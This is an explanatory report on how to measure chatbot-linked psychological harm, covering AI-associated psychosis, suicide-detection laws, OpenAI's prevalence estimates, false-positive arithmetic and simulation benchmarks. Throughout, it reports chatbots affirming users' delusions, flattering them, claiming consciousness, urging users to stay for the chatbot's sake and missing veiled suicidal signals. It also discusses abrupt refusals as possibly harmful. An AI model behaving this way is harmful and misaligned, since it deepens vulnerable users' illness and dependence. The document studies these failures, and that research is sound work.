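# Building trustworthy indicators of AI-linked psychological harm from thin evidence

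## Psychological harm from chatbots and the indicators used to track it

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce fitting replies by training on very large collections of text. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are general assistants. Others, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer AI companions, characters users can befriend, confide in or treat as romantic partners. Journalists, clinicians and families have described users who developed delusions, became suicidal or withdrew from other people during long periods of chatbot use. Legislators have begun to respond. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) reports around 100 chatbot bills in US legislatures this year, 16 of which became law. Chinese rules in force since 15 July 2026 forbid providers from inducing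 emotional dependency or undermining users' real-world relationships, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

A harm indicator is an observable sign, with a rule for measuring it, that people take to show that harm is occurring or likely. For example, "the share of weekly users whose messages mention a plan to end their life, as judged by two trained reviewers" qualifies because it specifies what to count and how, whereas "users seem distressed" does not. An indicator framework is a published set of harm indicators, with the evidence for them, the thresholds at which someone must act, and the prescribed responses.

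### The harms at issue

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality. Its best-known symptoms are hallucinations and delusions, which are fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift. AI-associated psychosis means psychotic symptoms linked in time or content to chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. No diagnostic manual recognises it. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, prefer this term to the popular "AI psychosis" because nobody has yet established a causal link. Most of the cases they review involve delusions, while hallucinations are rare. Three themes recur: users believe that they have had a spiritual awakening or uncovered a hidden truth about reality, that the chatbot is conscious or divine, or that it returns their love. Typically, the person first uses the chatbot for everyday tasks and gradually develops unusual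 beliefs, which the chatbot affirms.

Chatbot use and mental illness could be linked in several ways. In Ariel Bleicher's UCSF Magazine article *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, psychiatrist Karthik Sarma compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers one of his patients takes during manic episodes (periods of abnormally high mood and energy). The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it. Chatbot use might likewise be a symptom, or it might bring forward or worsen an episode that was coming anyway. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he adds that nobody knows for sure. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, mention anecdotal reports of chatbots triggering psychosis in people with no known history of mental disorder. These reports don't settle the question, because people with no known history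 may still be vulnerable.

A suicidal crisis is a period in which a person is thinking about, planning or intending suicide. The concern is that a chatbot may encourage such thoughts, or miss them and fail to direct the person to help.

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot, beyond mere fondness, that is strong enough to displace other people or duties, or to harm the person's wellbeing. Sarma's group is developing a screening questionnaire that asks, among other things, whether a person prefers the chatbot's company to that of family and friends. He stresses that no single answer is necessarily a problem. Loneliness is the distress of having less or poorer companionship than one wants. A person can be lonely without relying on a chatbot, and relying heavily on one can make a person feel less lonely, at least for a while.

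### Three kinds of indicator

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts, and the chatbot agrees. He also writes that he has not slept for four days. A week later a hospital admits him. The chatbot's agreement, the message about sleep and the admission are different kinds of evidence, and each can occur without the others.

Indicators of model behaviour record what the chatbot does. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of these indicators from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The test replays part of a real conversation to a model, lets it write the next reply, and uses a second model to score that reply from 0 to 10 for a given behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. A score above a fixed cut-off counts as an occurrence. Developers can run a test like this on any model before release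 without putting new users at risk.

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) track eight chatbot behaviours, including claiming to be conscious, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human company. They argue that these behaviours should count only as risk factors. An affectionate reply may be harmless once but damaging as part of a long pattern, and its effect depends on facts about the user that the monitoring system has no access to.

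User signals are things the user writes or does that suggest trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides that the company uses to recognise possible psychosis or mania, suicidal intent and emotional reliance in conversations. China's draft rules would require providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases, according to the Carnegie Endowment's analysis (2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires companion chatbot operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. It also requires them to measure suicidal thinking by "evidence-based methods", but does not specify any. The yearly count of referrals will be hard to interpret alone because it rises both when more users are in crisis and when an operator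 gets better at spotting them.

Outcomes are what happens in a user's life, such as a hospital admission, a diagnosis, a score on a loneliness questionnaire or the hours spent with other people. They come closest to the harm itself but are the hardest to obtain, because a chatbot company's logs rarely contain them.

Other researchers have made similar distinctions. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives separate lists of 19 AI behaviours, 21 negative psychological impacts and 15 user contexts, derived from a survey of 283 people with experience of mental health problems. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) presents a framework for testing AI therapists on simulated patients. The framework distinguishes between immediate dangers such as clear suicidal intent, warning signs such as growing hopelessness, and adverse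 outcomes such as dropping out of treatment. Its warning signs are similar to user signals, except that the users are simulated.

### How researchers gather and check evidence

A few terms from medical and social research recur whenever people argue about these indicators.

In an observational study, researchers record what people do and how they fare without intervening. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Users whose engagement stayed high tended to report lower wellbeing and less time with other people in person. But users chose how much to chat, and some may have turned to a companion because their friendships were already failing. Statistical adjustment only partly corrects for this.

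In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets what. If half of a group of volunteers is randomly given a companion app, the two halves differ at the start only by luck, so a clear difference afterwards suggests that the app caused it. This reasoning applies only to the comparison that the researchers randomised. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a month-long study in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT daily. Whether people used voice made no difference. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but they had not been randomly assigned to heavy use, so this finding is observational even though it comes from a trial.

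A confidence interval shows how precise a study's estimate is. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Zhang and colleagues found that people who had interacted more intensively with Character.AI at the start had higher odds of still using it at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95, confidence interval 1.45 to 2.64). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval lies above it. For people who had come mainly for companionship, the ratio was 1.03 (0.81 to 1.31), which is compatible with slightly lower, equal or somewhat higher odds.

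In peer review, independent experts critique a paper before a journal accepts it. Kumari sits on the editorial board of the journal that published her article on chatbot psychosis, and the article includes a declaration that she took no part in its review.

Au Yeung and colleagues describe their summary of patterns in reported cases as a narrative synthesis, shaped partly by their own clinical judgement. This is looser than a systematic review, which collects all the studies on a question using a stated search and selection procedure, so that others can check what was left out. A systematic review of companion chatbots and loneliness, for instance, would list the databases searched, the dates covered and the reasons for excluding a study.

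Replication means repeating a study, with new people or new data, to see whether the result holds. Au Yeung and colleagues describe an earlier test with invented conversations in which every model reinforced users' delusions to some degree. Moore and colleagues used real conversations and different models, and again found delusion-linked behaviour in every model. The second result makes it more believable that models behave this way, but it adds no evidence about whether users became ill.

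### Three claims

Three claims come up repeatedly in debates about these harms, and they rest on quite different foundations.

One claim is that chatbots which validate delusions worsen psychosis in vulnerable people. The evidence consists mainly of case reports, press accounts, donated chat logs and tests of models, though there is also a recent study of medical records at Vanderbilt University. Some research examines how chatbots might have this effect. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) presents a statistical model of real delusional conversations, in which the strongest force sustaining the delusional content was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages. Public discussion has mostly blamed sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people tried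 to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer. Such overconfidence could plausibly contribute to delusion, but being overconfident about a puzzle is very different from psychosis.

The claim that heavy companion chatbot use increases loneliness rests on surveys, follow-up studies and short experiments, which have produced conflicting results. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes the evidence on wellbeing as mixed and cites longitudinal work that links heavier use with greater loneliness and dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) discusses experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. These findings could both be right, because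 the experiments measured relief over a single session or about a week, whereas the worry is that months of use crowd out other people. Zhang and colleagues reported results that fit that worry, but they measured wellbeing broadly and the associations were weak. The estimated path from early engagement through sustained engagement to later wellbeing was no more than 0.03 standard deviations. It is safer to say that heavy use is associated with loneliness than that it increases loneliness.

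The last claim is that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. This is OpenAI's own estimate, and no outside body has validated it. Unlike the other two claims, it is about how common these signs are, so even an accurate figure would not show whether chatbots had made anyone worse.

### Why the evidence is thin

Companion apps have spread widely only in the past few years, and in February 2026 Kumari and Otermans found no population-level study of chatbot psychosis. Zhang and colleagues followed participants for about a year, which is long for this field, and lost more than half of them during the study.

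Severe outcomes such as psychosis are also too rare to study in a few hundred volunteers, though that is enough to study loneliness. Suppose a harm affects one user in 10,000 in a given month. In a month-long study of 981 people, there would be about 0.1 cases on average. Researchers would have to follow about 30,000 people for that month to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and many more to compare groups.

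Chatbot companies hold most of the data. They have the conversations but seldom the medical outcomes, and independent researchers often have neither. Researchers outside the companies have relied in part on logs that affected users and families chose to submit (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). People who believe a chatbot harmed them are far more likely to submit logs than people who had the same conversations and weren't harmed, so the logs can show what a delusional spiral looks like but not how often one happens. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who has worked on such logs, told Mills Rodrigo that he wished the large model companies were more transparent with their data.

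Models also change faster than researchers can publish. In the logs behind *DelusionEval*, 89.5% of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as ChatGPT's default well before the paper appeared in August 2026. When Moore and colleagues gave the same conversation histories to several models, GPT-4o produced delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of the replies they scored and the later GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. The older GPT-4 Turbo did so in 32.3%, so the rate did not fall steadily from older to newer models. An indicator drawn from one model's conversations may therefore overstate or understate the risk from its successor, and readers cannot tell which from the release date alone.

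### The International AI Safety Report 2026 on wellbeing

The broadest official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They call the evidence on the psychological effects of AI companions "early-stage and mixed". Some of the studies they cite link heavy use with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The effects seem to vary with the user, the chatbot's design and the pattern of use.

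They find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental illness, but they note that systematic studies are lacking. Without such studies, a real harm could go undetected. They take seriously the possibility that people with existing vulnerabilities both use chatbots more and are more susceptible to having their symptoms amplified. They also report benefits, including small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression from chatbots built for that purpose. An indicator that treated all emotional use of chatbots as a warning sign would also count people who use these chatbots.

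Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" across AI risks. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

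## Whether an indicator measures harm

An indicator of psychological harm uses recorded data, usually text, to support a claim about a person. Anyone who plans to act on it early needs to know how many inferences that claim requires. If software flags a ChatGPT user's message as a possible sign of psychosis, the flag shows that ChatGPT harmed the user only if four conditions hold: the message fits the category, the words reflect the user's own state of mind rather than a short story or a question about a brother, that state amounts to illness, and the chatbot caused or worsened it. Evidence for any one of these conditions does not establish the others.

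### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

The best-known figures of this kind come from OpenAI. Its guides to sensitive conversations describe the signs to look for in users and good and bad ways for a model to reply. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the guides to estimate how many users showed each kind of sign and to score its models' replies.

| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard, August and October versions of GPT-5 (automated grading) | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' grading) |
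|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The categories overlap, so adding these figures would count some people twice. The two columns on suicide also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

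All of these are counts of language. OpenAI did not report interviewing the users or checking their medical records, so the 0.07% is not a rate of diagnosis. A woman with long-standing bipolar disorder who types to ChatGPT during a manic episode is counted the same way as a man whose delusions grew out of his chats. The estimate also has no comparison group. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms occur in every society, and some share of any very large user base would show them. An effect of the chatbot would be more plausible if the share were higher than among similar people who don't use chatbots, or if symptoms became more common in the same people as they used ChatGPT more.

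The 71–77% agreement among clinicians does not support the 0.07% figure, because the clinicians were judging whether a model's reply was desirable, not whether the software identified the right users. Chance could also explain part of the agreement, since two raters who each marked half of the replies as undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. Kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Assuming an even split, 71–77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair.

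The jump from 27% to 92% needs similar care. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model graded the replies, and staff built the new tests around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A new model would probably do better than the old ones on such cases even if it were no better overall, so some of the improvement will have come from this selection. By the automated scores, unsatisfactory replies in the psychosis and mania category fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. OpenAI estimated a drop of 65% in ordinary traffic, and clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o. The clinicians compared the new model with a different older one, so the numbers need not match, but the automated scores alone would give an inflated idea of the change.

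### False positives when few users are ill

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. OpenAI published neither with its estimate, so the following figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose that 700 of one million weekly users, or 0.07%, truly show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 630 of them and misses 70. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people. In total, it flags about 1,629 people, or 0.16% of all users, and only 39% of those flagged are true cases. The table repeats the calculation with other specificities.

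| Assumed specificity | True cases flagged | Others flagged | Share of users flagged | Share of flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 1.06% | 6% |

A detector that is right about 99% of healthy users would still be wrong here about 94% of the people it flagged, and it would overstate the problem fifteenfold. OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote, with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It also warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

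The calculation also runs in the other direction. Suppose that 0.07% is simply the share of users flagged. The specificity must then be at least 99.93%, because otherwise the false alarms alone would exceed 0.07%. The true share follows from a short formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

where the false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.99%, the true share is 0.067%. With a specificity of 99.95%, it is 0.022%, a third as large. Missed cases push the other way. A detector with no false alarms that caught only 30% of cases would imply a true share of 0.23%. OpenAI may have had people check the flagged conversations, which would remove many false alarms, but it did not describe such a check. Without one, the 0.07% could be several times too high or too low.

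To find out, clinicians would have to interview samples of flagged and unflagged users without knowing which were which. Missed cases are hard to find by random sampling. In the example above, 70 are scattered among roughly 998,000 unflagged users, so interviewing 10,000 of those users at random would find fewer than one on average. Researchers would do better to interview many users whose scores fell just below the cut-off and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to represent the whole population.

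### Laws that call for evidence-based detection

California's SB 243 does not specify what counts as an "evidence-based" method of measuring suicidal thoughts. The phrase could cover a questionnaire that researchers have validated in clinics, or software that matches human readers' judgments about which messages mention suicide. Even good evidence for either method might not show how many suicidal users of a companion app the method would miss.

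*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) covers California's law and two later ones, from Oregon and Washington, that take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's SB 1546 also requires evidence-based methods, but for detecting suicidal or self-harm thoughts or intent in what users type. Washington's HB 2225 requires only "reasonable methods", but extends them to expressions of eating disorders. All three laws require operators to disclose how many crisis referrals they issued in a year. Because the laws differ on what language triggers a referral, an operator could report different totals to different states from identical conversations.

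Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and privacy law, reports that no method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings is scalable, highly accurate or universally validated. Language models detect suicidal intent fairly well when a user states it outright, but they are inconsistent with passive suicidal thoughts. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without any thought of how or when. The model treated this as a philosophical remark and offered no crisis resources. Hanson expects such misses to make operators' public reports inaccurate. She also sees a conflict with privacy law, because better detection means inferring users' mental health from their messages, and statutes such as Washington's My Health My Data Act restrict the use of inferred health data.

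Her objection applies more strongly to prediction than to measurement. Predicting who will attempt suicide is very hard, even for psychiatrists. Finding out whether someone is having suicidal thoughts is easier, and clinicians have questionnaires for it. California's statute requires the easier task, so an operator could in principle meet the requirement by comparing its software's flags with questionnaire answers from volunteers among its own users and publishing the error rates. The statute does not require operators to make this comparison or publish the results.

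The annual count is an even weaker indicator. The California Legislature defined it as the number of times an operator issued a referral notification, so one person who receives five notifications adds five to the count. It also limited the report to that number and a description of the operator's protocols, which leaves out the number of users needed to calculate a rate.

Consider an invented operator with 10 million users, 0.2% of whom express suicidal thoughts during the year. Its software catches half of them and sends each a single referral, which makes 10,000. The next year it reports about 15,000. Any of the following changes would be enough by itself:

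| What changed | Users | Share expressing suicidal thoughts | Share of those detected | Other users wrongly flagged | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 10 million | 0.2% | 50% | none | 10,000 |
| More distress | 10 million | 0.3% | 50% | none | 15,000 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 0.2% | 75% | none | 15,000 |
| More users | 15 million | 0.2% | 50% | none | 15,000 |
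| More false alarms | 10 million | 0.2% | 50% | 0.05% | 14,990 |

Operators routinely change how they detect risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry information about serious risk from one conversation into later ones, so that ChatGPT can recognise a danger that no single conversation reveals. An operator that adopted similar notes might well issue more referrals even if its user population had not changed. A fall in referrals is also ambiguous, because users may stop mentioning suicide once they learn that any mention brings up a hotline number. Operators could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing the number of users and, whenever they change a detector, running the old and new versions on the same month of conversations. The difference would show how much of a rise came from the software.

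### Surrogate measures and the arrhythmia trial

Tests of chatbots produce surrogate measures, which stand in for the harm itself, rather than counts of users. Medicine routinely relies on surrogates because a trial that waits for strokes takes years, while blood pressure responds within weeks. The practice is sound when changing the surrogate reliably changes the outcome, but in a famous cardiology case it did not.

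A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, which can cause extra beats. These can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that doctors therefore had a plausible reason to suppress the extra beats with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, begun in 1987, tested whether doing so saved lives. Researchers enrolled 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, and assigned 755 to the drugs encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

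The investigators stopped the trial early, after a mean follow-up of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of dying from an arrhythmia (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times the risk of dying from any cause (1.6 to 4.5). Yet *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths. The surrogate, extra beats, had a believable mechanism and improved while more patients died.

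People still argue about the lesson. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the view of the philosopher Holman, who sees the affair as a case of massive bias from industry sponsorship and denies that it proves statistical evidence superior to knowledge of mechanisms. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors later applied the result to heart patients unlike those in the trial, a mismatch that evidence reviewers call indirectness. Neither objection shows that extra beats were a valid surrogate for death in the patients the trial did study.

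A chatbot test could fail in a similar way. A developer might train a model to hardly ever endorse a delusion, and the model might do this by cutting off anyone who voices a strange belief. The test score would improve, but the user might feel rejected or move to a less careful chatbot. No one has shown that this happens, but a score for endorsing delusions could not reveal it. The chatbot score is also further removed from the patient than the extra beats were, because cardiologists measured the beats in the people they hoped to save.

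### Tests on simulated users and recorded conversations

The most elaborate simulation so far is in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*. One language model played a user, and another scored the replies of the chatbot under test. The researchers created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or help with a risky plan. Each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns.

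Replies were most concerning when the simulated user was prone to psychosis or mania, and least concerning when the user had obsessive-compulsive disorder. Concern rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest concern scores and Grok 4 the highest, and newer versions generally did better than older ones, except in the Grok family. In an experiment within the simulation, the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were less concerning by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, which is good evidence that one concerning reply makes others more likely.

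In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases of harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and to write messages in which the user gets steadily worse. Four models replied, producing 157,054 message-reply pairs. GPT-5-mini judged that 37% of the replies it classified would worsen the situation, 53% would improve it and 10% would do neither. GPT-5 did best overall, but only 76.4% of its replies were helpful at the earliest stage of distress, compared with 93.0% at the fourth. That fits Hanson's point that models recognise an open crisis more readily than a veiled one.

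*DelusionEval*, the test by Moore and colleagues, uses real users' words instead of simulated ones. It contains 589 conversation histories, most of them about 20 messages long. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the start of these histories, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that used only short conversations would therefore understate the risk to people who have the longest conversations with chatbots.

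None of these tests could make anyone ill, which is a major practical advantage but also their main weakness as evidence of harm. In the simulation by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user deteriorated regardless of the chatbot's replies. "Worsens" in their results means that a judging model predicted a reply would do harm. Moore and colleagues also never fed a model's new reply back into the conversation. The simulated users in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues did react to replies, but they were instructed to provoke a failure, and the conversation stopped once they succeeded. The paper describes its results as a lower bound on the risk, which seems too strong because users who are trying to provoke bad replies may get more of them than ordinary users do.

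The judges can be wrong too. In the *Nature Medicine* study, 27 clinicians rated samples of the conversations. Their scores correlated with the judging model's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores for the same item correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the model is at least as reliable as an independent clinician. This is fair, but the clinicians agreed only modestly about what a concerning reply is. The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the clinicians' study was added after one reviewer objected to relying entirely on simulations and automated scoring. Another reviewer pointed out that good therapy for psychosis involves validating a patient's emotions, and that problems start when this extends to validating the beliefs. A judge that confuses validating emotions with validating beliefs will mark down good replies.

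Another judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a description of the scenario, including the expected bad outcome, but not the earlier conversation. Knowing the outcome may make an ordinary reply look sinister. In *DelusionEval*, the judging model agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Scores can also depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour when Anthropic's models played both roles, and 1.9 when GPT-5 did. The second score was still lower than any other chatbot's score with Anthropic's models, but the team did not retest the other chatbots with GPT-5, so the comparison is uneven.

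Researchers usually test a bare model through a programming interface, whereas the public uses a product with its own instructions, safety filters and memory of past chats. Moore and colleagues found delusion-linked behaviour in 86.2% of replies in the original transcripts, most of them from GPT-4o, but in only 50.3% when they tested GPT-4o again. Part of the gap arose because the team had picked conversations that went badly. Part may come from product features that the test left out, in which case the test underestimates how often users encountered this behaviour.

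A model can also score well on one indicator and badly on another, so a developer who tracks only one may overrate the model's safety. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was the least sycophantic model tested in *DelusionEval* and had one of the lowest rates of delusion-linked behaviour, at about 13% of replies. But it actively discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original transcripts and 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

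These tests are still useful as an early warning, because hospital admissions would take months to show a problem and might never be traced to a particular model. A bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. A chatbot that tells a simulated user that his neighbours are reading his mind will probably tell a real user the same sooner or later. Moore and colleagues caution against taking a good result to mean that a model is clinically safe. Once developers start training on a published set of test conversations, a good result is even weaker evidence.

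### What transcripts leave out

The deeper objection applies to real conversations as well as simulated ones. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues (2026), who are clinicians and researchers, argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, and some patients who express very disordered thoughts are no danger to themselves or anyone else.

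A test that scores a chatbot's replies can also miss harm. A user may lose sleep, stop seeing friends and think about little except the chatbot while every reply he receives is unobjectionable. Morrin and colleagues raise doubts about abrupt refusals, which many developers treat as the safe option. In psychotherapy, premature endings are associated with worse outcomes, and unplanned disconnections on crisis lines can interrupt efforts to calm a caller. They accept that this evidence doesn't prove chatbot refusals harmful. Still, a high refusal rate should not count as a good outcome until someone has checked what happens to the people refused.

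One proposal is for researchers to score whole dialogues and assess the people having them. After a conversation, participants could report how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to keep talking. Researchers could then follow their sleep and behaviour. For severe outcomes, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected episodes and that consenting patients donate their transcripts to be linked with health records.

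*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, has already directly tested whether simulated users can stand in for real ones, though only for medical advice. The study gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, as a control, any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Many users of the models left out symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion.

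The researchers then replaced the human participants with simulated ones. The simulated users got better results than the humans, varied less, and only weakly predicted how each model would do with people. The models were older, and diagnosing an invented headache is very different from living with a delusion. Still, the finding puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats a simulation as equivalent to use by the public. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) makes the general point that no benchmark, however well designed, can establish whether its own proxy resembles the real outcome; that requires data from people.

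### A study that would validate a chatbot test

Such a study could borrow the design of Bean and colleagues. Researchers would randomly assign consenting adults to talk for some weeks to one of several versions of a chatbot with different scores on an indicator such as *DelusionEval*. Before and after, interviewers who didn't know which version each person was assigned would measure the outcomes that Morrin and colleagues list. The researchers would then check whether the versions with worse scores left people more certain of unfounded beliefs, more agitated or more sleep-deprived.

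Comparing two versions would not be enough, because if one scored better and its users also fared better, any other difference between the two could explain the result. With eight or ten versions, researchers could see whether larger gaps in score go with larger gaps in outcome. They could also see whether the relation holds for versions that scored well in different ways, for instance by gently disagreeing or by refusing to continue. This second comparison would help detect a failure like that of the arrhythmia drugs, where a better score did not mean a better outcome.

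It would be unethical to knowingly give a badly scoring chatbot to someone who had recently been psychotic, so a trial would have to study people at lower risk than those the indicator is meant to protect. If a developer has a new version that it believes is safer but cannot release to everyone at once, it could study people closer to that level of risk by choosing at random who gets the new version first. This would create a fair comparison without giving anyone a worse product than they already had.

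A trial that measured hospital admissions would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly risk from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, at the usual 5% significance level. All of them would have to agree to let researchers link their use of the chatbot with their medical records. Only the largest companies have enough users to recruit on that scale, and they would need health services or outside researchers to supply the outcomes. The partners should publish in advance how strong a relation between score and outcome they would require. If the study found no relation that strong, developers could still use the test to look for bad replies, but they could no longer cite an improved score as evidence that fewer people were coming to harm.

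## What case reports and medical records can show

Until someone runs a trial on that scale, researchers must rely on individual accounts and clinicians' treatment notes to learn about real people who became ill during chatbot use. Drug regulators have long worked with this kind of evidence. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects without having to show that the drug was to blame.

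Regulators search these reports for safety signals, which are sets of reports that suggest a possible new harm and justify an investigation but don't establish cause. Identifying a signal usually takes more than one report, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*. The centre, which analyses reports for the World Health Organization (WHO), assesses each report and then weighs the whole series against criteria that Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. These include whether the findings are consistent, whether more exposure brings more harm, and whether the link is biologically plausible.

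Unverified reports matter because they are often the first evidence of a harm too rare for trials to detect. Checking a signal takes some staff time even if it proves false, but many people can be injured if a true signal is ignored until better evidence is available.

The reports don't prove that chatbots caused the illness, because some people would have become ill anyway. If 20 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time each year, about 180,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would do so even if the product had no effect, and many of them would tell it about their new beliefs. Thousands of sincere reports could come from this group alone. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes monitoring chatbots by recording any unintended psychological harm that follows the use of a digital system, from emotional dependence to psychosis, without assuming that the system caused it.

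### Judging a single case

To judge whether a drug caused one patient's reaction, assessors often use the WHO-UMC system. They consider whether the timing fits, whether an illness or another drug could explain the reaction, whether it eased when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it returned if the patient started again. The system is also used outside pharmacology. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, for instance, applies it to reactions to an acupuncture technique.

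In an invented case, a 34-year-old accountant starts using a chatbot for spreadsheets in January. In March he begins talking to it late into the night about a pattern in his clients' accounts, which the chatbot calls a major discovery. By mid-April he is sleeping three hours a night and believes that a bank is sending him instructions through the figures. He also smokes cannabis most weekends. On 2 May his wife takes away his phone and drives him to a hospital, where doctors give him an antipsychotic. The belief fades over three weeks. In August he stops the medication and goes back to the chatbot, and the belief returns.

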